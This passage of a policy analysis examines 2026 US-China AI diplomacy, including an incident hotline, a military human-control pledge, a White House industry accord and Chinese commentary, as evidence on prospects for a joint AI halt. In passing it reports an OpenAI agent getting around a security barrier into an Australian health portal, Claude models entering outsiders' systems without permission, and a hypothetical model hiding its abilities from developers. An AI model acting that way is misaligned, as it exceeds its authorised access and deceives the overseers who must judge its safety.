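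The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers the results in a few lines. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese State Council's text alongside the American one. The two texts contain the same commitments, and neither mentions training, compute or a pause.

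The American and Chinese texts do use different names for the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and prefers "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the new name, so in official American usage an ordinary chatbot is now "super intelligence". Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence in the usual sense, such as the one in MIRI's treaty, would have to define the term with particular care.

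### What the incident channel could do

CCTV compares the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after poor communication had made the Cuban Missile Crisis more dangerous. As a modern example, it cites a CNN story about a chatbot that American intelligence analysts were using, which misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the report. Chinese state television has its own reasons to dwell on an American mistake, but a direct line would be useful if something similar happened to a Chinese ship.

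The channel could help the two governments decide when to trigger a conditional pause. If they told each other about serious incidents, they would share some of the evidence for judging whether AI had become too dangerous. However, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough to report. EconoTimes adds in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements don't explain who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already running.

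A government also can't report what its companies haven't noticed. In June an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian medical data found a way around a security barrier and got into a government health portal. According to CCTV, OpenAI discovered this only in August and told Australia on 10 September. Even a perfect hotline could not have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner, though it could have shortened the delay between the discovery and telling Australia.

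The incentives to report are also weak. A government that reported that one of its laboratories had lost control of a model would be telling its main rival about a weakness, and perhaps about a new ability. The published texts don't oblige either side to send an alert. Small incidents will still provide some evidence about whether China would join an agreement and cheat. If American agencies learned that Beijing had concealed several serious incidents in China, they would have reason to doubt its reports under a halt, and Beijing could judge Washington in the same way.

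The Cold War precedent is mildly encouraging. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months of the hotline agreement. But Washington and Moscow took another nine years to agree on limits on their missiles, and few people who want an AI pause think they have that much time.

Bessent expects the dialogue to cover testing too. In a 10 November speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described sharing methods for evaluating advanced models. Shared methods could matter more for a pause than the hotline, because the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would depend on American and Chinese testers accepting each other's results. They would be only a first step, however, and nobody has announced the much larger one of letting the other country's testers examine an unreleased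 model.

### The military pledge in Shenzhen

Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human.

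The two versions differ greatly. If an officer sends a group of drones into an area and lets them choose their own targets, the second version allows it because a human launched the operation, while the first does not. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, a report from the state news agency Xinhua, says Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. The report mentions no separate military agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a stronger agreement than either government does, but BigGo is a news aggregator, and "guardrails"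 may be its loose description of the same pledge.

Even in its broader form, the pledge would restrict how armies use AI and leave companies free to develop it. It extends the two countries' 2024 statements on human control of nuclear weapons and, like them, should be easy to accept because commanders generally want to control their own weapons. It would also be nearly impossible to check, since an inspector might establish that an officer had pressed a button, but not whether the officer had thought about the machine's advice. Bessent said the pledge had "nothing to do with competition", so it is weak evidence of whether either government would accept a limit that required it to give something up.

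Chips remained in dispute. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new American controls, issued three days before the meeting, as a test of the improved relationship. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they could already buy because China was trying to build its own supply. If so, offering to relax controls on the H200 would do little to persuade Beijing to accept a pacing deal, and Washington would have to offer better chips.

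### Why Trump turned down anything more

Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Xi's visit ended. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reasons. He likened warnings that AI could kill everyone to climate change and the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia, both of which he calls hoaxes. He said people who wanted to slow AI were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". Asked about working with China, he said he would "rather not integrate" and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

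Trump's argument differs from Speaker Johnson's. A halt that also bound China would meet much of Johnson's concern, but Trump was turning down cooperation that would include China because he expected to win without cooperating.

In the two-country example at the lower risks, the United States does better in a race than in a joint halt if its chance of winning is above about 69 percent. At the higher risks, the halt is always better. A president who believes that AI is fairly safe and that his country is far ahead should therefore refuse a joint halt even if China were certain to keep it. Better inspections would not change the mind of someone who reasons as Trump does. He would accept a halt only if he became more worried about AI or less confident of winning.

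Trump's remarks fit Kokotajlo's guess that the United States was more likely than China to refuse a deal. They also weaken the China objection as a description of American policy, because the government raising it has declined to find out whether China would join one.

Other officials were more open to an agreement. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, supports dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). His objection would rule out the UN-style agency that PauseAI wants, and probably the council in MIRI's draft treaty. It applies less to Plan A, in which each country would regulate its own companies. Johnson had made a similar distinction between a global regulator and a deal with Xi.

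David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, called the company heads' proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. Bessent argued that the American lead was the best defense against Chinese models that hackers were already using. Both are arguments against slowing American companies. Neither directly addresses a verified halt that includes China, although Bessent's would be somewhat weaker if Chinese models also stopped improving.

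In November, Trump sounded friendlier but did not change his position. Xiong reports that he asked for more cooperation with China on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". On the same trip he opposed global regulation of AI, saying it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so his request could mean almost anything from trade to safety research and is not evidence that he wants an agreement on machines that outperform humans.

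### The White House accord

Trump prefers AI companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September, he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks in the two-page document.

1. Each company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
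2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The monitoring should cover help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, and companies should make sure their models don't break into other systems. The last point follows four cases reported by Anthropic, in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems without permission, and other incidents disclosed by Meta and OpenAI. The six companies will also meet regularly to develop common standards.

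The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accept that governments may eventually need to turn it into law. Under the accord, if an outside auditor finds that a model in training is hiding its abilities from its developers, the board's committee should make sure the company deals with the problem. As Mascellino describes it, the accord doesn't require the company to stop training, tell the government or wait for anyone's approval.

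The accord avoids the China objection because it calls for audits and reports, which slow a company very little, so China gains almost nothing by ignoring it. A stricter version that stopped training when an auditor found something alarming would bring the objection back, since no Chinese company has signed.

The accord might still help a later agreement. Auditors who know how a laboratory normally works would be well placed to confirm that it had stopped, and the United States would need such auditors to keep its side of a deal. Beijing would have little reason to trust auditors chosen and paid by American companies, so it would want its own inspectors or some way to check the auditors' work.

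### What Chinese officials have said

Xi has called more consistently than Trump for AI to remain under human control. He did so at the White House in September (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026) and again in Shenzhen. Beijing described the new dialogue with the US as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

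None of these policy statements accepts or rejects an international limit on training. "Human control" could mean a halt until scientists know how to control advanced AI, or leaving an official in charge of a system that keeps improving. Domestic safety standards don't rule out racing either, since American companies also have them.

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo gave the clearest official response to Amodei. Asked about Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only make it harder to govern AI well, and that he wanted open and inclusive development. He rejected Amodei's account of China but did not address a speed limit that applied equally to both countries.

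The claim that China would refuse to join a halt remains untested, because Washington hasn't offered one. Xi's public support for safety is weak evidence that Beijing would listen to an offer. A country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the country ahead to be careful, and Xi's words have so far not required China to give anything up. A good test would be a modest offer that requires a real concession, such as reporting every training run above an agreed size.

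### Chinese commentary on a slowdown

The harshest Chinese criticism came from *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article the state-run Global Times published six days after Amodei's essay. It accuses American company heads of using safety to protect their dominance. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, told the paper that they were trying to turn "short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that leading companies can easily afford more tests and audits, while smaller competitors would struggle to pay for them.

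Global Times also contrasts Anthropic's statements with its purchases. The company has signed computing deals worth more than $180 billion with three suppliers, besides paying SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a company waiting for its rivals to slow down still needs chips to serve its customers. But someone in Beijing who reads about these purchases can reasonably wonder how much Anthropic intends to slow down.

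The charge is stronger against Amodei's plan to keep the chip controls while asking Beijing to accept a limit. Liang Huaixin, a researcher at a Beijing university, told Global Times that such demands reveal a "desire to preserve US AI advantage". Amodei says openly that democracies should stay ahead, so on this point he and Liang disagree mainly about whether that is good.

Trump thinks a slowdown would throw away the American lead, and Global Times argues it would make the lead permanent. Both can be right, because American companies would lose the lead if they slowed down alone but keep it if both countries halted. Beijing might accept a halt that let China catch up first, but that is the result Trump most wants to avoid. Verification can't settle this conflict, though both sides could care less about who was ahead if they both feared the technology.

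Global Times presents open models as China's alternative. It reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, and that developers had made more than 113,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. A halt would leave these models in use but prevent better ones from replacing them, so Beijing would give up one of its most successful ways of gaining influence abroad.

Before the September summit, some commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it was losing, and pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). American models were still several months ahead by most measurements, but if Beijing believed the commentators were right, it would see little reason to accept a freeze.

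Other Chinese figures are far more worried about AI itself. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation against catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction and signed the 2023 call for a pause, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. Fu and Zeng don't speak for the government, and neither do the analysts in Global Times, though a state-run newspaper is unlikely to print a view that the leadership strongly opposes.

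In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

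The essay suggests that a Party official can now take loss of control seriously without seeming to repeat an American argument, though it doesn't commit China to slowing down. Kokotajlo is doubtful about a deal partly because he believes China's leaders don't take this danger very seriously. If the essay reflects their views, China may be closer to the higher-risk case in the two-country example, where it prefers to halt if the United States does. Its leaders would then have to deal with an American president who calls the danger a hoax.

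### A route through other countries

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November that other countries help set the terms. In a speech published by his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

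The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. An agreed definition of an incident would fill an obvious gap in their hotline, and independent checks could give other governments some experience with inspection. Xi's statements on human control would make it awkward for China to reject the compact's main principle.

The United States is the harder case. Stan reports that Washington has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Kratsios's objection to global governance would apply to the compact even more than to talks with Beijing. The G20 normally works by consensus and can't enforce its declarations. Britain could gather a smaller group if Washington refused, but it would include hardly any frontier developers besides Google DeepMind, whose parent company is American.

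Burnham's four subjects do not include limits on AI development. He has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain too would wait for others before binding its own companies. Before Britain takes over, the United States will host the G20 leaders in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. The main issues they left unresolved in Shenzhen were a set of tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
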